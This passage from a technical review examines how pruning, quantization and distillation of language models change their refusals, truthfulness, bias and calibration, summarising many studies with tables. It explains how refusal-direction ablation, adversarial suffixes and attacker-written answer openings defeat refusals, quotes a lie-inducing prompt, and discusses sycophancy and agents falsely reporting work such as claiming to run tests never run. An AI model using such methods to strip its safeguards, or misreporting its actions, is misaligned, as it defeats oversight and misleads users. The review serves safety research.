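| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.8 → 7.7 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.9 → 8.1 |

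Si and colleagues conclude that aligned models still contain small subnetworks responsible for harmful output, and that pruning can remove them. But Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless prompts doubled, so pruning seems to have made that model more likely to refuse prompts in general, not just harmful ones. This side effect was smaller in the larger models. In Mistral Nemo, unsafe answers fell by 20 percentage points while refusals of harmless prompts rose by 8.

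Recalculating the scores after each removal was essential. When 3 percent of the weights were removed in a single pass, answer quality in Mistral-7B fell from 8.1 to 2.7, and 11 percent of answers were still unsafe. The iterative method also worked on a copy of Mistral-7B already quantized to 8 bits, reducing unsafe answers from 20.7 to 3.8 percent.

Pruning the same share of a model's weights can have opposite effects on safety, so which weights a method removes can matter more than how many. Evidence on model internals supports this. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing 3 percent of parameters was enough to compromise safety. The paper's method protects the parts of the network that seem to support refusal whenever it detects an adversarial prompt. With 30 percent of the model pruned, its refusal rates were up to 50 percent higher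 than those of an otherwise similar method using the same amount of compute.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation on the same tests

To compare the three kinds of compression directly, von Rad and colleagues ran the same tests on models compressed in all three ways. The following figures show how much of the original score each version kept:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
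|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pruning, half the weights* | | | | |
| Wanda, anywhere | 40% | 101% | 79% | 77% |
| Wanda, two in every four | 31% | 96% | 51% | 89% |
| SparseGPT, anywhere | 48% | 101% | 76% | 78% |
| SparseGPT, two in every four | 30% | 99% | 47% | 92% |
| *Quantization* | | | | |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 81% | 84% | 99% | 87% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 88% | 102% | 97% | 96% |
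| *Distillation* | | | | |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 47% | 86% | – | – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 61% | 84% | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 57% | 72% |

AWQ and SmoothQuant preserved safety well in both models. GPTQ lowered the safety score by 13 to 16 percent, but Qwen kept 99 percent of its reasoning performance, so a capability test would have missed the loss. Kadadekar found a more severe version of this pattern in smaller models. All three distilled students lost at least 14 percent of the safety score, and Low-Rank Clone had the lowest safety score in the table.

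Across the 17 combinations of method and model, the correlation between general performance and safety was −0.04. A sample this small can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

After pruning with Wanda's two-in-four pattern, Llama kept 96 percent of its safety score, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77 to 4 percent, so it may seem safe mostly because it can no longer do much. Qwen's results also suggest this, since the two-in-four pattern hurt its reasoning more than unrestricted pruning did but left it with a higher safety score.

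The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests, so it can stay the same while a model becomes more permissive, like the balanced score in the planner experiment. The researchers tested distilled student models that others had already trained, so the distillation scores reflect those developers' choice of training data as well as the method itself.

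### What a student has to learn or keep

A quantized or pruned model starts with the weights of the model that passed the safety tests. A distilled student is usually a different network, so its safety depends on its earlier training and on what it learns from the teacher.

If the student has had no safety training, it must learn to refuse from the teacher's outputs, which contain few refusals unless the prompts include requests that call for them. Refusals might fail to pass to the student for the same reason as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* finds that most existing backdoors do not pass from teacher to student because their triggers rarely occur in the text used for distillation.

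A student model that already refuses harmful requests may lose this behavior as it learns something else. Most recent experiments study this case.

### Harmless examples in a chat format

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. Half of the training signal came from these answers and half from the larger model's next-token probabilities. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

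In one condition, the examples had the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a chat. In the other, they were plain text. The researchers then tested every student in the chat format. They also fine-tuned students on the same chat-formatted examples without a teacher. For each student, the table shows the test on which chat-format distillation raised the attack success rate most:

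| Student and test | Original | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The chat format harmed safety more in all three students. But Gemma and Qwen became just as unsafe without a teacher, so the harmless examples caused their loss of safety, not distillation itself. The teacher seemed to add to the harm only in Llama.

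Budathoki and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. When only the student used the chat format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0 to 18.3 percent, and Llama's on HarmBench rose from 12.2 to 13.4 percent. The large increases occurred when both teacher and student used the chat format. A student may simply learn less when its teacher uses a different format.

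The researchers suggest distilling on plain text and then using the model in the chat format. However, the students trained on plain text improved less at ordinary tasks. The method also seems to move part of the damage to plain-text requests instead of preventing it. When the researchers tested the plain-text Gemma student on such requests, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 41 percent, compared with 20 percent for the original model. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the format, so an attacker could use plain text.

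Mixing the formats did not solve the problem either. With half the training examples in each format, Gemma gained nearly all the usefulness that chat-format training provides, but the success rate of attacks against it still rose to 39 percent.

### Refusals that made students less safe

The obvious remedy is to distill the refusals themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini, which resists jailbreaks well, wrote the answers, and three smaller models learned to imitate them. The researchers tested the smaller models on 3,150 other prompts, including some in Swahili and Javanese, which the training data did not cover.

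All three attack success rates went up. The researchers suspected certain of o1-mini's answers, which they call "boundary" refusals. These do more than decline. They discuss a sensitive part of history, for example, or play along with a risky scenario while avoiding anything harmful. An AI judge put 33 percent of the answers in this group and 57 percent among simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone gave much better results:

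| Student | Original | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen on the full data, but Llama's increase could have been due to chance. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result of 19.8 percent.

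A student that sees only the final text may not learn why o1-mini engages with one sensitive request and declines another, and may just learn to engage. This would explain why removing the nuanced answers helped, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Removing them also made the dataset smaller, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a random sample of the same size. Their main results also don't include over-refusal, and a student trained only on short refusals could score well on harmful prompts by refusing almost everything.

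Part of the increase in unsafe answers in Swahili has a different cause. Before training, 87 percent of Qwen's Swahili answers were meaningless or irrelevant. Afterward, this share was about 10 percentage points lower, and the share of unsafe answers had risen by a similar amount. The student had become better at Swahili but not at refusing in it. Improving a model's command of a language can therefore expose a lack of safety that its incoherent answers had hidden.

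All three students also scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower on school mathematics. Removing the boundary refusals did not prevent this drop, so it probably has a different cause from the loss of safety.

### How a teacher's weakness passes to its students

Sometimes a student model's refusals weaken because of its teacher. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two teachers by altering their activations as they generated text. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, once normally and once at each of several strengths of alteration. Students from the same model family as their teacher then trained on these answers, and the researchers measured how often each student complied with 100 harmful prompts.

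| Strength of interference | Llama 2 7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. At the greatest strength, Qwen's student rose from 6 to 60 percent and its teacher from 4 to 92, a ratio of 54/88, or 0.61. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing, and then their increase was between a quarter and a third of the teacher's.

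With only 100 test prompts, the smaller differences are unreliable, but the largest are well beyond chance. The experiment does not show whether the students inherited the teachers' weakened refusals specifically. It did not test altering the teachers' activations in random directions, which might also produce answers that erode a student's safety training. When the intervention was strongest, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs on the harmful test prompts were degenerate, so it disrupted more than the teacher's refusals.

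The result resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their experiments, a teacher model instructed to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer cats. Checking the data for unwanted content would not have revealed the preference.

However, subliminal learning may depend heavily on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when all of the student's weights could change. The effect also depended on context. One student named wolves as its favorite animal in 50 percent of answers when its standing instructions matched those from training, but in only 13 percent when it had none. The untrained model named wolves in 9 percent of answers.

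The students of the weakened teachers also trained with LoRA, all with the same settings, so their transfer ratios may not apply to full training. But they learned from ordinary answers instead of numbers. A teacher that never hesitates may write visibly more eager answers even to harmless prompts, and a student could learn that tone without any hidden signal.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

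The best-known distilled models with a safety problem are several Llama and Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and placed this family among the three least safe. The distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they were based on.

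The scoring makes the gap look larger than it might seem to a user. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content, so reasoning models produced more text that could be marked unsafe. They also used each model's worst result across several attacks. But the scoring can't fully explain the gap, because the gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning and were among the three safest.

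The teacher, R1, is a more likely cause. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 did not have extensive safety training and gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also seemed much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. The models distilled from R1 therefore had few good refusals to learn from.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determines whether the model refuses. In gpt-oss-20B, the decision develops more gradually. The paper suggests that a distilled model may learn to imitate careful reasoning without learning to do it. If so, an attacker who can supply the first sentence could often decide whether the model refuses.

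The difference was much smaller in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), where six models distilled from R1 identified risky content correctly 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the undistilled models. The two results are compatible because recognizing risky content is easier than refusing to produce it under attack. *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) notes that many papers try to improve the distillation of reasoning, but few have examined the harm it can do.

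### Pruning depth, healing data and teacher outputs

A developer has most control over three things: how much to remove, what data to use for healing and whose answers the model imitates.

Small models tolerate little pruning. When Dhoka and colleagues removed one of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, the model kept at least 75 percent of its score on every ability except mathematics. Removing two layers eliminated function calling and most of the margin by which its safety score exceeded chance. Removing four left five of the six abilities no better than chance. A safety test of one version is therefore weak evidence about a version with one layer fewer.

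*Healing data.* The mix of healing data affected refusal more than the amount. Healing Qwen on an equal split with more than four times as many tokens, 4.48 million in total, hardly changed its refusals. It still refused 52 percent of harmless prompts, almost exactly the same share as the original model whose answers it was imitating. Leaving out the safety data had a far larger effect. Developers who want a healed model to refuse unsafe prompts but not harmless ones therefore need examples of both, with better answers than an overcautious original would write.

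The strongest teacher is not always the best source of refusals. Students became less safe when they copied o1-mini's more subtle answers, whereas those that learned from an unaltered teacher in their own model family stayed almost as safe as the teacher. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students of the unaltered teachers trained on far fewer examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having the student write its own safety data. An added instruction prompts the student to reason about possible harm, a separate safety model discards unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest. The method assumes that the student can still recognize harm but that its habit of following instructions keeps it from refusing.

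Safety training after distillation can also make up for a poor teacher. In the Chinese tests, it raised the R1 students' accuracy at identifying risky content from 74.0 to 83.1 percent, higher than the undistilled models had scored.

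## Honesty and bias after compression

Most models compressed to 4 bits judge simple statements about as accurately as the originals, but they change many of the answers the originals were unsure of. At 3 bits or fewer, some models guess when they should answer "unknown", correct stereotypes less often, or abandon right answers partway through their reasoning. There seem to be no direct tests of whether compression makes models give in to users more easily or report their own actions less honestly.

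### Four kinds of honesty

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web access for the capital of Australia. The chatbot's activations may distinguish the true answer, Canberra, from false ones, which is what researchers usually mean when they say a model "knows" something. Even then, it may not answer "Canberra". It may also express more or less confidence than its record on such questions justifies, or falsely claim to have looked the answer up.

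Compression could damage any of these abilities and spare the others. Most studies measure the text that compressed models generate or the probability they assign to each answer. A few also examine activations.

### True and false statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False". The statements covered six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. Some contained a negation, and others combined two claims with "and" or "either/or". The 4-bit versions used AWQ or GPTQ. The 2-bit versions used AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from shared lookup tables. Some of the models labeled these percentages of the statements correctly:

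| Model and version | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Either/or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 97 | 93 | 95 | 56 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 95 | 92 | 90 | 55 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 97 | 93 | 95 | 59 |
| 2-bit, one large table | 85 | 92 | 91 | 49 |
| 2-bit, two small tables | 68 | 49 | 81 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, original | 95 | 86 | 81 | 61 |
| 2-bit, two small tables | 77 | 53 | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96 | 93 | 92 | 58 |
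| 4-bit AWQ | 94 | 90 | 74 | 42 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96 | 93 | 93 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 98 | 97 | 97 | 90 |
| 2-bit, one large table | 97 | 95 | 93 | 84 |

Most 4-bit versions scored within a few points of the original models. The main exception was the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on "and" statements, 17 on "either/or" statements and 8 on a separate set of common-knowledge claims. The GPTQ version of the same model lost no more than 3 points on any test, so 4-bit precision alone can't explain the loss.

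At 2 bits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost little, but two smaller models lost a lot. (The paper's text attributes the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B to the version with one large table, but its results show it in the version with two small ones.) These two models seem to have lost comprehension rather than honesty. Their accuracy was about chance on negated statements, but 68 and 77 percent on plain ones. A model that can't process the word "not" will mislabel negated statements even if it has no tendency to deceive.

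In tests by von Rad and colleagues, truthfulness, unlike safety, rose and fell with general performance, which also suggests that it depends on general ability. Quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept 91 to 93 percent of the original model's truthfulness score. The two distilled students kept 71 and 54 percent, and one pruned version kept 56 percent.

Fu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. On a multiple-choice measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.7 originally, about 56.5 at 4 bits, and 51.7 and 49.5 in the two 2-bit versions. When it answered in its own words, the share of truthful answers barely changed, except in the 2-bit version with two small tables, where it fell from 60 to 56 percent. The other 2-bit version gave informative answers to 44 percent of the questions, up from 27 percent. The prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment"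 unless they were completely certain, and such replies count as truthful but uninformative, so that version probably attempted more answers without knowing more.

DoLa, which chooses tokens by comparing a model's later layers with its earlier ones, raised the 4-bit AWQ version's multiple-choice score from 56.5 to 65.9. It also raised the original model's score to 66.5, so most of the gain does not come from repairing damage caused by quantization.

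### Models told to lie

The abstract of *Quantized but Deceptive?* describes quantized models as "very susceptible" to misleading prompts. Fu and colleagues put 18 instructions before the statements that the models labeled: six to be honest, six neutral, and six to lie, such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." The instructions to lie often made the models label statements wrongly.

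However, the full-precision models did the same, so quantization did not create this weakness. Quantization might still make models somewhat more likely to obey such prompts, but Fu and colleagues leave that question to future work. Also, a model that lies when told to is following instructions, which is different from deceiving a user who expects the truth.

To test whether the models still represented the truth internally while lying, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a layer's activations whether a statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorizing topic-specific facts. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was almost always right, whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies. It worked nearly as well on the 4-bit AWQ version as on the original.

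The probes show that the information was present, but not that the model used it. Kadadekar similarly found that an internal signal for harmful requests survived in models that had stopped refusing. Fu and colleagues report probe accuracy only for the original and 4-bit versions, so it is unclear whether the 2-bit versions that mislabeled so many statements still distinguished true from false internally.

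### Readiness to answer "unknown"

For many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the honest and correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't give enough information. One might describe a man and a woman at an engineering event and ask which of them is the engineer, without giving either one's job. Choosing the man suggests a stereotype.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 such questions to three models at five levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 3. Each model answered every question five times at each level, for a total of 911,100 answers. The researchers then took the questions on which the original model had never given the stereotyped answer, and counted how many got it at least once after quantization. They also measured perplexity on other text:

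| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 28% |

A question needed only one stereotyped answer in five to count as affected, but the affected questions usually changed completely. The reported averages imply that at 3 bits these questions got the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten. Changes at 8 bits were tiny, which suggests that random variation explains little of the effect.

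Averaged over the three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent, a relative decline of 17.4 percent. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization makes models less able to withhold judgment, so that they revert to stereotypes absorbed in pretraining. Their averages support only the claim about withholding judgment. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 percentage points, from 17.5 to 24.2 percent, which accounts for only half of the lost "unknown" answers. The other half must have gone to the person who did not fit the stereotype, so on average the models seem to have started guessing. Mistral is a partial exception, because at 3 bits it chose the stereotyped answer more often than it would have by guessing at random. The researchers did not test the pretrained models, so they could not check directly for a reversion.

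They also argue that standard quality measures don't detect the problem. This holds for Mistral, whose perplexity rose by only 10 percent at 3 bits, but not for Phi, whose perplexity rose by 83 percent, an increase any engineer would notice.

Quantization can make models say "unknown" more often when they should answer. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) compared 50 quantized versions of ten small and medium-sized models with their originals. The tests included BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, so "unknown" is wrong. Twenty-six versions gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those also gave more wrong "unknown" answers. An 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B would look like an improvement on the bias score alone, because its biased answers fell by 15 percentage points, but its wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.

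The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Only 14 of the 50 versions moved in the same direction, toward more bias or less, under all five prompts tested.

### Changes that cancel out

Many of a model's answers can change after compression even when its overall bias score stays stable. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 sets of questions. On one set, 21 percent of the answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the overall score did not change significantly. Across the study, changes toward more bias were about as common as changes toward less.

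The original model's uncertainty was a good predictor of which answers would switch. Answers it was unsure of switched 10 to 20 percent of the time, while answers it was confident in switched less than 2 percent of the time on most sets. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers switched, so uncertainty probably causes some of the instability. This matches the prediction that compression affects borderline cases most. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

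Changes in bias after compression can cancel out in the average even though some groups face more bias than before. Within a single model, bias against some social groups worsened by up to 18.6 percent while bias against others fell by up to 14.1 percent.

### Correcting a stereotype in open-ended writing

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model would correct a prejudiced text or elaborate on it. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) instead asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen3.6. An AI judge counted how often each one challenged the stereotype, corrected it or declined to continue.

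Down to 4.0 bits per weight, this share never fell by more than about 1 point. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every version tested. The two most compressed versions of Qwen often repeated the opening they had been given, which shows malfunction rather than prejudice. The 1-bit model kept writing and endorsed the stereotype in 28 percent of its answers, compared with 8 percent for the original Qwen, yet it still refused nearly all harmful requests. Gemma at 2.2 bits also endorsed more stereotypes, by 17 points according to one judge and 5 according to the other.

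These results are consistent with the damage that Rath and Maliakkal found at 3 bits. Ferrara measured the files labeled "3-bit" and found that they stored 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. None of Ferrara's models stored between 2.8 and 4.0 bits per weight, and they were also much larger than Rath and Maliakkal's.

### Reasoning models that keep hesitating

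In a reasoning model, uncertainty can change both the answer and how the model reaches it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, quantized five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, four of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When only the weights were quantized, to 4 bits, accuracy and output length stayed close to those of the original models.

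Harsher compression made the models less accurate and their reasoning longer. With 3-bit AWQ, the smallest model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. 3-bit GPTQ had a smaller effect, with 71.6 percent accuracy and 6,800 tokens. Larger models were also less affected.

Lotfi and colleagues sorted the smallest model's errors with the help of an AI judge and counted the cases where the model reached the right solution but did not commit to it. These made up 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit AWQ version's 265.

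The researchers then had the original model and the 3-bit version predict the next token after the same text. Their predictions differed most on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols and formatting. They also tended to differ more where the original was more uncertain (rank correlation 0.92).

Any small disturbance would produce much of that correlation, because close decisions are the easiest to change, as in the analysis by Tran and colleagues. Quantization can therefore affect hesitation just by adding noise, since hesitation often occurs where a model is uncertain.

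Lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words during generation shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average, usually without reducing accuracy. In the smallest model's 3-bit AWQ version, this eliminated up to 58 percent of the errors in which the model abandoned a correct answer. Lowering the scores of random words had no consistent effect.

These results may matter to anyone who reads a model's reasoning for signs of error or bad intent, though Lotfi and colleagues did not test this inference. In a heavily quantized model, "wait" may reflect rounding error instead of a real problem with the previous step. Conclusions reached partway through the reasoning also become a poorer guide to what the model finally does. The 3-bit AWQ version found and then abandoned the right answer on 28 percent of all problems, compared with 4 percent for the original. Suppressing hesitation words could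 make the text easier to read but might also remove a real warning.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. (This is unrelated to the calibration data used in quantization.) Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised this error in two models that were already overconfident, from 0.18 to 0.33 in one with 0.6 billion parameters and from 0.24 to 0.28 in one with 1.7 billion.

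*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that average confidence changes little at 4 bits and usually falls slightly. The two findings are compatible, because a model becomes more overconfident if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. Overconfidence can also be easy to reduce. When *Bits or permutations?* averaged the smaller model's probabilities over four orderings of the answer options, the 4-bit error fell to 0.09.

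Confidence matters most when a system uses it to decide whether to answer at all. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, quantized eight models to 4 bits with GPTQ and gave them questions about a passage, some of which the passage could not answer. They measured how often each quantized model agreed with its original on whether a question was answerable. The models agreed 74 percent of the time when the quantized versions were calibrated on Wikipedia text, and 85 percent when they were calibrated mostly on questions the original was unsure about.

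This is some of the better evidence for the averaging argument, since changing only the calibration text preserved much more of the behavior. But calibrating on random questions already brought agreement to 83 percent, so most of the gain came from using questions instead of articles. The mix that worked best here also did worse than several others on ordinary multiple-choice tests, where every question has an answer.

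Anyone who quantizes a model should also reset any confidence threshold that determines when it answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set these thresholds separately at each precision. The error rate then stayed below the 10 percent target even at 4 bits, although quantization changed how many questions the models answered.

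All these studies calculate confidence from the model's output probabilities, while most users see only what a chatbot says about its certainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that these two signals are distinct and that each helps predict when a model will decline to answer. Compression could therefore preserve one signal but not the other.

### Sycophancy and honest self-reports

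Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when they object. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated how compression changes it. The truthfulness score that von Rad and colleagues report includes sycophancy but averages it with hallucination and two kinds of misinformation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B at 4 bits and full precision, but only to check that quantization had not caused another effect the study was measuring. The two versions gave the same initial answer to 39 of 40 questions, but that is weak evidence about how often each gives in when a user objects.

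Theory also doesn't settle whether compression should make models more or less sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models rarely drop an answer when a user objects, while every post-trained model they tested sometimes does. Compression might therefore reduce sycophancy if it erased part of post-training, or increase it if it made models less confident in their answers. However, when the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as ones they were unsure of, so lower confidence might make little difference.

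The largest gap is that none of these studies tested whether a compressed agent reports its own actions honestly, such as whether it admits that it skipped a step or claims to have run a test that it never ran. Labeling statements about cities is poor evidence on this, because an agent can know facts about cities and still misreport its work. Fu and colleagues say their tests do not capture lies of omission or strategic deception over several turns. A test of self-reports would have to give the original and compressed agents the same tasks and compare what each one says it did with a log of what it did.

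## What is damaged inside the model, and whether it can be repaired

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually leaves its internal signals that a request is harmful almost intact, even in some models that have stopped refusing. The damage therefore seems to be mostly in the step from recognizing a harmful request to declining it, and an hour or two of computing can restore most of the lost refusals. Heavy pruning does broader damage, and the model also starts to write nonsense. Researchers have tested most repairs only on harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the repairs also restore honesty.

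### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A "direction" is a pattern of change across that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages.

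Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (2, 5) on harmful instructions and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (0, 4), so the direction lies entirely along the second activation. Removing the direction sets that activation to zero, and adding it raises the activation by 4. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

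Later work confirmed the effect but found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible tasks. Even so, steering a model with any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

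If harmfulness and refusal are separate, compression could damage a model's recognition of harm, its ability to refuse, or the connection between them.

### Few weights and first words

Two other explanations of why safety training is fragile date from 2024. Wei and colleagues argued that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, an attacker who supplies a compliant opening can often get the model to continue. Under either explanation, a small error in those weights or first tokens could make a model answer many requests it would otherwise refuse.

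Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked instead for the weights a model needs to produce harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to such answers, excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set the largest remaining contributors to zero. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, but they refused harmless requests more often, including questions about personal finance.

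These results support the idea that a very small set of weights can have a large effect, although these weights support harmful answers rather than refusals. They also qualify the account based on first words, because the pruned models returned to refusing even after the researchers had written the opening of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the harmful knowledge itself had survived.

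### The refusal direction in compressed models

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found a refusal direction in every compressed version of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B they tested. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

In the quantized versions, the direction was almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). In versions with half their weights pruned, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones, but their attack success rates do not fit the explanation well:

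| Version | Similarity to original direction | Plain harmful requests | Requests with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
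| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

The direction changed by almost the same amount in two versions of Llama 2, but one complied with 17 percent of plain requests and the other with 60 percent. In both models, the Wanda version whose direction changed more was safer. The similarity also depends on where the researchers measured it. Their procedure picks the layer and token position where the direction works best, and it picked a different place in every pruned version except the one with a similarity of 0.90.

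An unchanged direction does not guarantee safety either, as Kadadekar found in quantized models that had lost many of their refusals.

The choice of calibration data predicted safety better. Pruning with refusals as calibration data protected both models against adversarial suffixes, as we would expect from the averaging argument. But the calibration and test prompts both came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, so the benefit may be smaller for other requests.

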